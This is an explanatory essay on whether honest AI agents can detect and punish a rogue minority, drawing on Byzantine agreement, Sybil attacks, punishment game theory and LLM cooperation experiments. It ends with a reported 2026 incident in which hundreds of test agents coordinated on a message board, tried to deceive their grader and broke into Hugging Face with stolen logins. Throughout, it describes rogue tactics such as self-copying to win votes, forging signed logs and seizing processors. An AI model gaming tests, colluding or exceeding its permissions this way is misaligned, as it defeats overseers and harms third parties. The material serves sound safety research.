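On a network, the detective would be an agent with a reliable way to check the others, such as logs that the rogues can't alter. The models assume that the detective is never wrong. But an AI detective might be too lenient with rogues that have flaws like its own, much as the markers in Goel and colleagues' study favoured AI models that made mistakes similar to theirs.

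### Agreement when some members lie

Mafia needs an honest moderator to count the votes and announce the result. Agents on a network may have only each other's messages to rely on, and a rogue could tell one agent that agent 31 is guilty and another that it is innocent. A failure in which a group member may send false or conflicting messages to the others is called a *Byzantine fault*. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes a group of generals, some of them traitors, who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger.

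In the basic problem, a commander, who may himself be a traitor, sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The same result applies to any single report that a group must share, such as one agent's statement about what it saw in a log.

Three generals can't solve this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has now heard two conflicting orders, and he must attack because the commander is loyal.

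Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully passes on what he heard. The first lieutenant has heard the same two messages as before, so he can't tell the situations apart and attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the commander's order to retreat. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats. Exchanging more unsigned messages doesn't help, because the traitor can keep lying consistently.

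A fourth general is enough to solve it. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If the third lieutenant is a traitor, the other two each hold the true order twice and at most one false one, so both follow the true order. If the commander is the traitor, he can send three different orders, but the lieutenants are all loyal and pass them on truthfully. They end up with the same three values and reach the same decision. (If there is no majority, they follow a default that they fixed beforehand, such as retreat.)

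The rule for larger groups follows from the case of three. Suppose that some method let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of *f* of them. A single traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, which the method can handle by assumption, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such method exists. A smaller group fails for the same reason. The number of members *n* must therefore satisfy

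*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1,

and Lamport and colleagues gave a method that works whenever it does. Ten agents can tolerate three liars, because 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. Four liars would require thirteen agents.

A hundred agents can tolerate 33 liars, so five are well within the limit. But if members can tell different peers different things, an honest majority of 60 to 40 does not guarantee agreement. The limit of 33 covers every kind of failure, so an honest agent that crashes, misreads its instructions or passes on garbled messages also counts toward it.

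The original method also requires many messages. With more than one possible traitor, the lieutenants must pass on what others told them about what the commander said, and each additional possible traitor adds another round of relaying. For ten agents and three possible traitors, one report takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages, and the group would have to repeat the process for each agent's report. Later methods need far fewer messages, but the limit on the number of traitors stays the same.

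### What signatures add

The traitor in the example with three generals succeeds because the first lieutenant can't check what the commander told the second. Lamport and colleagues therefore considered messages with signatures that anyone can verify and nobody can forge for a loyal general. If a treacherous commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants show each other the orders they received. They then know he is a traitor and use the same rule to choose between the orders. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on the order however many traitors there are.

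When a group votes on its members' reports, agreeing on what each member said is not enough. If most of the reports are false, honest agents may agree perfectly on what was reported and still make the wrong choice. According to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), 2*f* + 1 processors are enough to cope with *f* faulty ones if they use digital signatures. On that rule, ten agents could tolerate four liars instead of three.

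Signatures are reliable only if the signing keys stay secret. If the five agents copied the keys of thirty others from a server, the network would have thirty-five members whose signed messages couldn't be trusted, though only five had gone rogue. And a signature proves who sent a message but not whether it is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, agreement ensures only that every processor uses the same meaningless value. On the network, all ninety-five honest agents might hold the same forged log, validly signed by one of the five, and still need another way to find out that it is forged.

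### Why one agent, one vote fails

All of these limits depend on the number of members, which a rogue can change if it can copy itself. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes how a single hostile participant in an open computer network can pose as many. It shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

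The five agents on the network would not need many copies of themselves. Against ninety-five honest agents, 43 extra copies would give them 48 of 143 votes, one more than the Byzantine limit allows without signatures. With 91 extra copies, they would have 96 votes, an outright majority. An AI with enough spare processors can add a copy just by starting a program, whereas human conspirators have to recruit people, who may refuse or inform on them.

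One answer is to give votes only to verified identities. The company's staff could issue each agent a certificate when they install it, and other agents would ignore anything without one. Brin's plan for a kernel in a specific piece of hardware has the same purpose. Certificates stop unauthorised copies from voting, and Douceur named certification by a trusted agency as one way to prevent the attack. But the agents then depend on whoever issues the certificates. If the five obtained that administrator's password, they could admit a thousand new voters with valid certificates. Certification also doesn't help if most of the certified agents are copies of one flawed model.

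Weighting votes by computing power would remove the need for a register. Each agent could show its weight by solving puzzles that take a known amount of work, so a rogue that split itself into a thousand identities would gain no votes without more processors. But honest and hostile participants rarely have equal resources, and Douceur called it unrealistic to assume that they do. The rule would also limit the five agents only at the start. Suppose they begin with 5 per cent of the processors. Each processor they seize from honest agents adds to their votes and reduces the others'. With 34 per cent they are past the limit for unsigned messages, and with 51 per cent they win every vote, even though the voting was supposed to restrain them.

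A vote could instead belong to each human principal, meaning the person or organisation for which an agent works. A firm's thousand agents would share one vote, so making more copies would gain nothing, and model families with many copies would lose their advantage. The idea appears to have little research behind it. One obvious weakness is that a rogue agent would cast its principal's vote until the principal noticed. People could also register shell companies to gain votes, which is Douceur's problem again, though registering companies is much slower than copying software. Inside one company, all hundred agents have the same principal, so they would get a single vote and still need a way to decide how to use it. The method is better suited to disputes between the agents of different organisations.

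However a group weights its votes, somebody must keep the register, measure the computing power or identify the principals. Peers can watch each other and vote by themselves, but an authority outside the group, most likely a human one, must decide who may vote.

### Moving the majority without winning a vote

Rogues might also change what other agents regard as normal. If agents judged misconduct by what most of their peers do, a persistent minority could slowly make seizing processors look like ordinary scheduling. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested how easily a small group can overturn a convention among language models.

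The agents played a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, and both won 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents weren't told that they belonged to a larger population, and they remembered only their last few encounters. Even so, groups of 24 soon settled on one letter. They settled on some letters much more often than others, even when a single agent with an empty memory showed no preference between them.

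To test how stable the conventions were, the researchers started with populations in which every agent already used the same one of two letters. They then added committed agents that always used the other letter. Each population had 24 copies of one model, or 48 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers counted a takeover when 95 per cent of recent encounters succeeded on the new letter.

The share of committed agents needed for a takeover ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) in a population of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67 per cent, a majority, with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Much of the variation came from the letters themselves. A small group could replace a letter that the model's populations tended to abandon, but replacing a letter they favoured took a much larger group. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct dropped the weaker letter with no committed agents at all. For comparison, Ashery and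 colleagues cite an experiment with people that supports a threshold of about 25 per cent.

These agents had no reason to prefer either letter, and an agent with a rule against taking processors would presumably be harder to sway. The agents' very short memories probably also helped the newcomers, because a few encounters could replace everything an agent remembered. The models are also old now. But the spread from 2 to 67 per cent means that no single figure for a safe majority applies to both people and AI agents, or even to both a model and its successor. A rogue group could also learn which conventions a model drifts towards and push only for those.

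### Whether model agents can reach agreement

Byzantine agreement assumes that loyal members follow the method exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that language models often don't, in tests with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on any one of these numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or without a result after 50 rounds.

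With no liars present, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Telling Qwen3-14B that liars might be present, when there were none, reduced its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, which is a problem for a group that has to watch for rogue members.

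Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. Eight honest agents should be able to cope with up to three liars, so only the group with four exceeded the limit. The liars were also weaker than Byzantine traitors, because they had to send the same message to everyone. Agreement still collapsed with a single liar. The honest agents seldom settled on a wrong number but mostly ran out of time, partly because the voting rule made stopping harder as liars joined. With four liars, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. Delay would be enough for the five on the company's network, because they go on taking processors while the others confer.

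In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some of the liars pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to keep the honest agents from agreeing. In principle, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven liars. With six, the agents failed in all 30 trials, whether a trial lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

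The researchers then added a simple filter from the older theory. If there may be *f* liars, a program removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before each honest agent sees the rest. At most *f* false numbers can lie on either side of the honest range, so every remaining number falls within it. With this filter, the groups agreed in nearly every trial, even when the program allowed for six liars and there were fewer or none. The filter did so well partly because these liars always chose extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could get past it by choosing numbers within the honest range.

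The models in both experiments are small, and moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B alone made a large difference, so leading models may do much better at such games. The filter also suggests that capability isn't the main obstacle. Agents can reach agreement by running a fixed program instead of negotiating in words, much as they would use a calculator for sums. The network's developers would have to install the program beforehand and make sure that honest agents followed its result.

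Real tasks are harder than choosing a number. Jo and Park (2025) observed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that if a group appoints a leader to propose an answer, a lying leader can waste its turn, and several in a row can cause long delays. A majority may also accept a poor answer just because it came first. In Jo and Park's alternative, several agents score every answer, and the group combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few extreme scores can't move it far, but the method needs an honest majority among the scoring agents.

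Giving more weight to confident agents doesn't remove that condition. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that an honest agent can't tell which of the messages it receives come from liars, and that liars can fake confidence too. Its experiments use tasks whose answers can be checked objectively. A mathematical proof or a piece of code, for example, can be tested regardless of who wrote it.

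An accusation rarely comes with a test like that. It also has no middle value, so if thirty agents blame agent 31 for the missing processors and thirty blame the five, a filter that removes extreme values has nothing to remove. The honest agents could settle the matter with one record of who started each process that none of the hundred could alter, but someone would have to set it up before the night they needed it.

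## What makes agents punish defectors

Suppose the hundred agents do have a record that none of them can alter, and all ninety-five honest agents know which five took the processors. Each honest agent must still decide whether to spend its own time and computing power on stopping them. The majority argument depends on enough of them choosing to do so. Game theorists have studied the same decision in people and animals for decades, and researchers have recently begun to test language models in similar games.

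### When the threat of exclusion works

The simplest sanction is to stop dealing with an offender. Suppose belonging to the group is worth *b* to an agent each round, because the other members answer its requests and share resources with it. The agent can break the rules once for a gain of *g*. The others catch it with probability *p* and then exclude it permanently, starting in the next round. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. This weight is low if the agent is impatient or may not be running for much longer.

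An excluded agent loses *b* in every later round. Seen from today, the first of these losses counts as *bd*, the next as *bd*², and so on, and the whole series adds up to *bd*/(1 − *d*). Exclusion deters the agent if

*g* ≤ *p* × *b* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

With *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 9 when detection is certain, so the agent gains nothing from an offence worth less than nine rounds of membership. If half of all offences go unnoticed, the limit falls to 4.5. The limit also depends heavily on *d*, the weight on the future. With certain detection, it is 99 at *d* = 0.99 but only 1 at *d* = 0.5. An agent that its company will replace tomorrow therefore has little to lose from exclusion, however good the monitoring is.

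Wrongful expulsions also weaken the threat. If the group expels an honest agent with probability *q* in each round, membership is worth less and good behaviour does less to protect it. The limit becomes (*p* − *q*) × *b* × *d* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). With *p* at one half and *q* at 5 per cent, it falls from 4.5 to about 2.8. The five rogues could therefore weaken deterrence for everyone just by forging logs that get innocent agents expelled.

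Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a more general result of this kind. If every player prefers some outcome to the one that selfish play would produce, repetition can make the better outcome rational for all, as long as another round is likely enough. The proof uses a "grim trigger", in which everyone keeps to the agreed behaviour until someone deviates, and then everyone returns to selfish play, possibly for ever. But the theorem doesn't rule out worse outcomes. In the games they study, it is also rational for each player to defect in every round if all the others do.

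The threat of exclusion deters selfish agents only if no agent knows which round is the last. In a known final round, there are no later rounds to be excluded from, so a selfish agent defects. The others expect this, so they have nothing to lose by defecting one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

### Defection that ends the game

The condition assumes that the group survives the offence and can still exclude the offender. If the five agents seize all the processors and the only administrator account, the other ninety-five no longer control anything they could exclude the five from.

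Suppose an attempted seizure succeeds with probability *s* and gives the agent *c* in every later round, while a failed attempt leads to exclusion. Staying in the group is worth *b* per round. The threat of exclusion deters the attempt only if

*s* × *c* × *d* / (1 − *d*) ≤ *b* × *d* / (1 − *d*),

which comes down to *s* ≤ *b*/*c*. If control is worth a hundred times as much as membership, the attempt pays as soon as its chance of success exceeds 1 per cent. Patience no longer helps, because a patient agent also puts more weight on the long future in which it would hold power. Detection after the event doesn't help either. A penalty twice as bad as exclusion would only raise the limit to about 2 per cent.

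The other agents can still make the attempt less likely to succeed, but that depends on their speed and strength, not on the threat of later punishment. Peer sanctions therefore work best against small, repeated offences that leave the group intact, such as taking a few processors too many.

### Who pays for the punishment

Somebody has to carry out the sanction, even for small offences. Suppose that removing the five rogues would be worth 1 unit of computing power to each of the ninety-five, and that doing so takes 30 units in total, however many agents share the work. The group would use 30 units to gain 95, but an agent that did the work alone would use 30 to gain 1. If sixty agents shared the work, each would use half a unit, but any one of them could leave it to the other fifty-nine and still benefit.

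Game theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Unlike ordinary free riders, second-order free riders contribute to the common good, but they leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) write that those who punish defectors provide a public good, so cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. They cite earlier work by Boyd and Richerson, which found that when punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first but never becomes more than modestly common.

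Tewolde and colleagues cite players that always cooperate as an example of second-order free riders. An AI model that helps everyone, including agents that cheat, fits that description. On the company's network, the best-behaved agents by ordinary standards might be the least useful against the five.

Laboratory and field data suggest that people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will never be repeated, when they have nothing to gain from it (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003, *The evolution of altruistic punishment*). How this behavior evolved is a puzzle, because existing models allowed altruistic cooperation among unrelated individuals to last only in small groups.

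One remedy, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod explored in 1986, is to punish agents that fail to punish. If each agent that stays out of the fight against the five loses more than half a unit, joining becomes the better choice. Imposing that penalty may also leave an agent worse off, so the rule has to cover agents that fail to enforce it at any level. The rule can then sustain itself, since each agent expects to be punished for not punishing. Enforcement also takes little effort once almost everyone complies, because there are few offenders left. But this doesn't explain how a group gets to that point. The first agent to enforce the rule would have ninety-four bystanders to punish, and it would have to distinguish those that ignored the theft from those that never knew about it.

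Agents could instead wait until enough others are ready to act. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters together if enough of them take part. On the network, each agent could promise to act only if sixty agents promised the same, so none would face the cost of 30 alone. With exactly sixty promises, an agent that withdrew would save half a unit but lose the one unit it would gain from the removal, so all sixty have a reason to stay.

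The plan needs a reliable count of promises. The five rogues could promise to join and then do nothing, leaving fifty-five agents to attempt what they thought required sixty. The rogues would also be warned by the call for promises. If nobody expects others to promise, nobody gains by promising first, so a group can stay passive even though all its members would prefer to act.

### Punishment can enforce any rule

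Both remedies work just as well for a bad rule as for a good one, because an agent's best choice depends on what it would gain or lose, not on whether the rule does any good. Suppose the agents adopt a rule that nobody reports misconduct to the staff. An agent would gain 1 unit by reporting, but the others would then take 5 units from it. They would also take 5 from any agent that refused to help punish, while an agent that helped would lose half a unit. Each agent therefore does best by keeping silent and punishing any that report.

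*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that punishment can sustain behaviors other than cooperation. A group of AI agents that punished reliably could hold its members to almost any norm, including one that harmed all of them or the people they worked for. The third premise therefore requires that agents be willing to punish and that they punish the right things.

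People seem more willing to punish defection than nonconformity. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Participants' partners either mostly cooperated or mostly defected. Participants punished defectors when most partners cooperated much more often than they punished cooperators when most partners defected. So a harmful norm may be hard to establish among people, even if it would be stable once everyone enforced it. AI agents might have inherited this tendency to punish defection from human writing, but these experiments can't show that because they tested only people.

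### Whether language models punish

Experiments on cooperation in groups of language models draw heavily on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which AI agents had to share a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake, without using it up. GovSim had no costly sanctions, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added them in a public goods game, where players pay into a common pool that benefits everyone.

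Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If everyone contributed everything, each got back 32 tokens, but each agent recovered only about 4.6 of its own 20, so it could gain about 15.4 by contributing nothing. Before contributing, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each member received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or spend on the others. Each token spent on another member either gave that member one token as a reward or took away three as punishment.

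Punishment was cheap enough to work in this game. If all seven agents were in the group with sanctions and six of them each spent one token to punish a free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. If one of the six kept its token, the free rider would lose only 15, slightly less than it had gained, unless another member spent more. Punishment could therefore fail because one member left it to the others, which is the second-order problem on a small scale.

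Some models cooperated about as well as people. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment the game was based on. OpenAI's reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, cooperated less. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. In their written reasons, they often said that contributing nothing would earn them the most.

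The models that cooperated hardly ever punished. People had punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88 and were lowest among the most cooperative ones. GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 97.5 per cent of the time and had a ratio of 0.00. These groups cooperated mainly because their members contributed anyway, and they had few free riders to punish. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would have treated five determined free riders. Agents also received new labels in each round, so none could track an offender from one round to the next. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the reasoning models were each run only once.

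### Votes on rules

Peers may find it easier to punish when they have agreed on what counts as an offence. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents write the rules for a shared fishery. In each round, an agent decided how hard to fish, saw how a few others were doing and could punish one of them at a loss to itself. Each agent then proposed a rule in plain language and voted on the proposals, and the winning rule applied in the next round. The agents received no formula linking their choices to their results. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when the first agent starved or after 50 rounds.

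In a lake where fish multiplied quickly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to 50 rounds, while groups running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o lasted about 30. In a lake where fish multiplied slowly, groups of smaller models collapsed early whether they started with selfish or altruistic principles. Some altruistic groups in the lake where fish multiplied quickly fished so little that a member starved.

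The researchers then removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from the success of others survived for 16.2 rounds on average. This rose only to 17.6 rounds when agents could learn from others but not vote, and to 27.1 when they could vote but not learn from others. Groups that started out selfish and could only vote survived longest, averaging 38.2 rounds, possibly because agents who watch each other's results also copy those who overfish successfully for a while.

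Punishment was available in all of these runs, so they can't show how much it contributed. Gupta and colleagues switched it off in a separate simulation of simple agents that followed fixed formulas, and the fish stock then collapsed faster. The study supports having language models agree on a common rule, but it didn't test whether they would keep to the rule without penalties.

### Managers and elections

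A group can also give the job of punishing to one member. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game for five agents. A manager saw what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. In each round the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token spent took three from an agent or gave it three. In most versions the agents elected a manager every five rounds, and they could exchange public and private messages. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

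The researchers report that Grok cooperated in 16 per cent of cases when left alone and in all cases under a manager. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so one token counted as much as twenty. The groups with managers could also talk, while those left alone could not. Talking without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent. Qwen cooperated in 62 per cent of cases with talk alone and in 56 to 76 per cent with a manager, depending on how the group chose the manager. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from conversation.

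Groups that mixed five of the six models allow a fairer comparison, because all of these groups could talk. With an elected manager, they cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate was 99.5 per cent in the group that lacked Qwen but between 80.5 and 90 per cent in the five groups that included it. A manager seems to have helped the groups with Qwen, though each group was run only twice without one.

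These unmanaged groups were also a test of what a cooperative majority can do by itself. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing nearly all of its tokens for 20 rounds. In every unmanaged group with both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector in five but not two. That conclusion fits poorly with one of their own groups, in which Qwen played with Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini. Those four all cooperated most of the time when left alone, but the group's cooperation rate was only 85.5 per cent. It would have been 80 per cent if Qwen had contributed nothing and the other four had cooperated in every round. Apparently it mattered which models made up the majority, as well as how many there were.

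In another test, a manager from one model family oversaw four workers from another. Claude and Grok workers cooperated in every round under any manager, even Qwen. Qwen workers cooperated at rates of 91 to 95 per cent under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, well above their rate under Qwen managers. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers' identity determines whether they cooperate, but Qwen's improvement suggests that the manager's identity mattered too. None of the managers punished or rewarded anyone. The power to punish may have been enough to deter the workers from defecting, or the conversation may have persuaded them to cooperate.

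Elections almost never removed a manager. In groups of copies of one model, the incumbent won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the incumbent lost 4 of 48, and each time the role passed between Grok and Claude. Agents who voted against the incumbent usually split their votes among several challengers, so the incumbent won with the largest share. However, these elections were a weak test of whether agents would remove a bad enforcer. In single-model groups, voters could only replace one copy with another, and the mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly.

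Paying the manager addresses the second-order free-rider problem directly, because it compensates the agent that bears the cost of punishing, but it also makes the job worth having. When the researchers added a salary of 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to make private offers in exchange for votes, and Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns. Claude made about 20 without a salary and 24 with one, while GPT-4o made none in either case. The agents honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. On the company's network, a salary would give a police agent a reason to do its work, but also to keep its post by any means available.

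### Repetition, reputation and contracts

*CoopEval* compares several ways of making selfish agents cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points and had it play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every combination. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates, they averaged 7 in single games. All the newer models defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

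Repeated play with the same partners raised the average to 59. When partners changed every round but could see each other's recent record, the average was only 32. This second arrangement is more like a large network, where an agent often meets others it has never dealt with. A fuller record lowered the score to 23, although in theory it should help, because it shows whether a player defected out of greed or to punish another defector. A group also needs this information to punish its bystanders.

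In the games with records, the agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time when their partner had defected in the previous round. This is punishment in one sense, but defecting earns a player more points in that round anyway, so it doesn't show that the agents would give up something of their own to stop a defector.

The researchers also varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent, and repeated play worked about equally well throughout. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, even though the weight on the next round matters so much in it. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point at once and costs it 1 point in each later round, so the condition holds whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. The games with changing partners are harder to explain, because agents in them cooperated more when another round was less likely.

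Two other arrangements did best. In one, players could hand their decision to a mediator, a program that followed a published plan based on how many players had done so. This raised the score to 70. In the other, players could agree on a contract that paid or charged them for what they did, and the score reached 80. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In most cases at least one proposal had everyone's approval.

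Contracts and mediators succeed because the game enforces them automatically, at no charge to the players, and a player that has signed can't back out. On a real network, someone would have to run the system that collects the payments, and a rogue with an administrator's password could switch it off. Repeated play needs no such system. It also did much better, scoring 99, when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. This suggests that competitive pressure rewarded cooperation, at least under repeated play.

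### From game points to real stakes

The agents in these games could lose only points. Whether they would behave the same way in a fight over the company's network depends partly on whether they respond to stakes at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20, in a game without sanctions.

Six players held 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group collected at least 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost all their savings with a probability that the researchers set between zero and 100 per cent. A group that cares only about its average earnings does better to meet the target when the risk is above 50 per cent and to contribute nothing when it is below. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human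 groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent and none did at 10 per cent.

Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero, close to the 20 units that would be an equal share. Four also paid when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave away 20.9 units on average in that case. Several models gave the right answer when the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more, and then played as before. (A very cautious player might pay at any risk above zero, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk.)

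On this evidence, larger stakes alone might not change how a model behaves, which gives some reason to expect its behaviour in small games to carry over. The instructions mattered more. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff counted, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, from 18.0 under otherwise similar wording. This may also help explain why the newer models in *CoopEval*, which were told to maximise their own points, defected so consistently. A model's record in such games may reflect its instructions as much as what it would do for the group.

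Cooperation was also fragile, which matters for collective punishment. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents met the target every time because each agent paid exactly its share, but this meant that a single agent's failure to pay would make the group miss the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. The sixty agents that promise to act only if all sixty are needed would have the same weakness, and a larger reserve would again give each agent a reason to leave the work to others.

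The stakes in this experiment were still only described in a prompt, and a model may treat a described catastrophe as an exercise. In the games with sanctions, a free rider could withhold its tokens but could not do much of what makes a real confrontation dangerous, such as disabling the agents that punished it, copying itself or taking over the pool. All the agents also had explicit permission to use the sanctions, which deployed agents may lack. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents respond to small offences than of how they would respond to an attempt to seize control.

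Developers might avoid the second-order free-rider problem by training agents to act against rogues out of habit, without weighing each time what they would lose. Such habits seem possible, since some models contributed their share even when they gained nothing by it. But agents may follow habits regardless of circumstances. When its partners contributed so much that the group had already met its target, Grok 4.20 still contributed another 16 units per game on average. An agent with an equally rigid habit of punishing might keep cutting off its peers after the rogues had gone, or act on the first forged log it received.

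## What groups of AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not asked them to attack the site. The agents used a message board to plan the attack. Hundreds of other agents could read the board, and any of them could have refused, objected or raised the alarm. Unlike the games with tokens, the incident shows how agents treated rogue peers when the harm was real.

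### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to attack one program through one specified weakness, and its instructions said that using any other method would count as failure. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

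Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

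Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. Some that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. On the evening of July 8, one posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and by July 13 about 1,200 had used it.

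The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. However, they thought the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in a forbidden way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive it. On July 10, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked and 21 in helping their peers. OpenAI did not in fact check how the agents reached their answers, so the agents could have passed by handing in the ones they already had.

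### Whether the attackers were a minority

The 700 attackers were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched. They made up 3.5 per cent if there were 20,000 agents in all, and less if there were more. But they were about 58 per cent of the agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack, though some may soon have moved on to other things.

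The low figure is not very reassuring, because most of the other agents presumably never learned of the attack. They did not refuse to join it or try to stop it, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had found the board.

The high figure may overstate how readily an ordinary agent would join in. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and that such agents may have been easier to sway. He wrote it for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, before outside investigations had finished.

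Only agents that knew about the attack could have restrained the attackers, and nearly all that knew joined in. Many had gone rogue before then. Most messages on the board shared ways to cheat, which the agents' instructions forbade, so a newcomer with doubts would have found few loyal agents to side with.

The agents in the attack were also very similar. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many faced the same kind of impossible task. This looks like a common-cause failure, and the group resembles the population in which one model family supplies most of the agents. A mixed group might have behaved differently, but the incident provides no evidence either way.

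### The agents that held back

Many of the attackers wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that suspected another of uploading malicious data to Hugging Face and refused to get involved at all. Another agent chose not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details.

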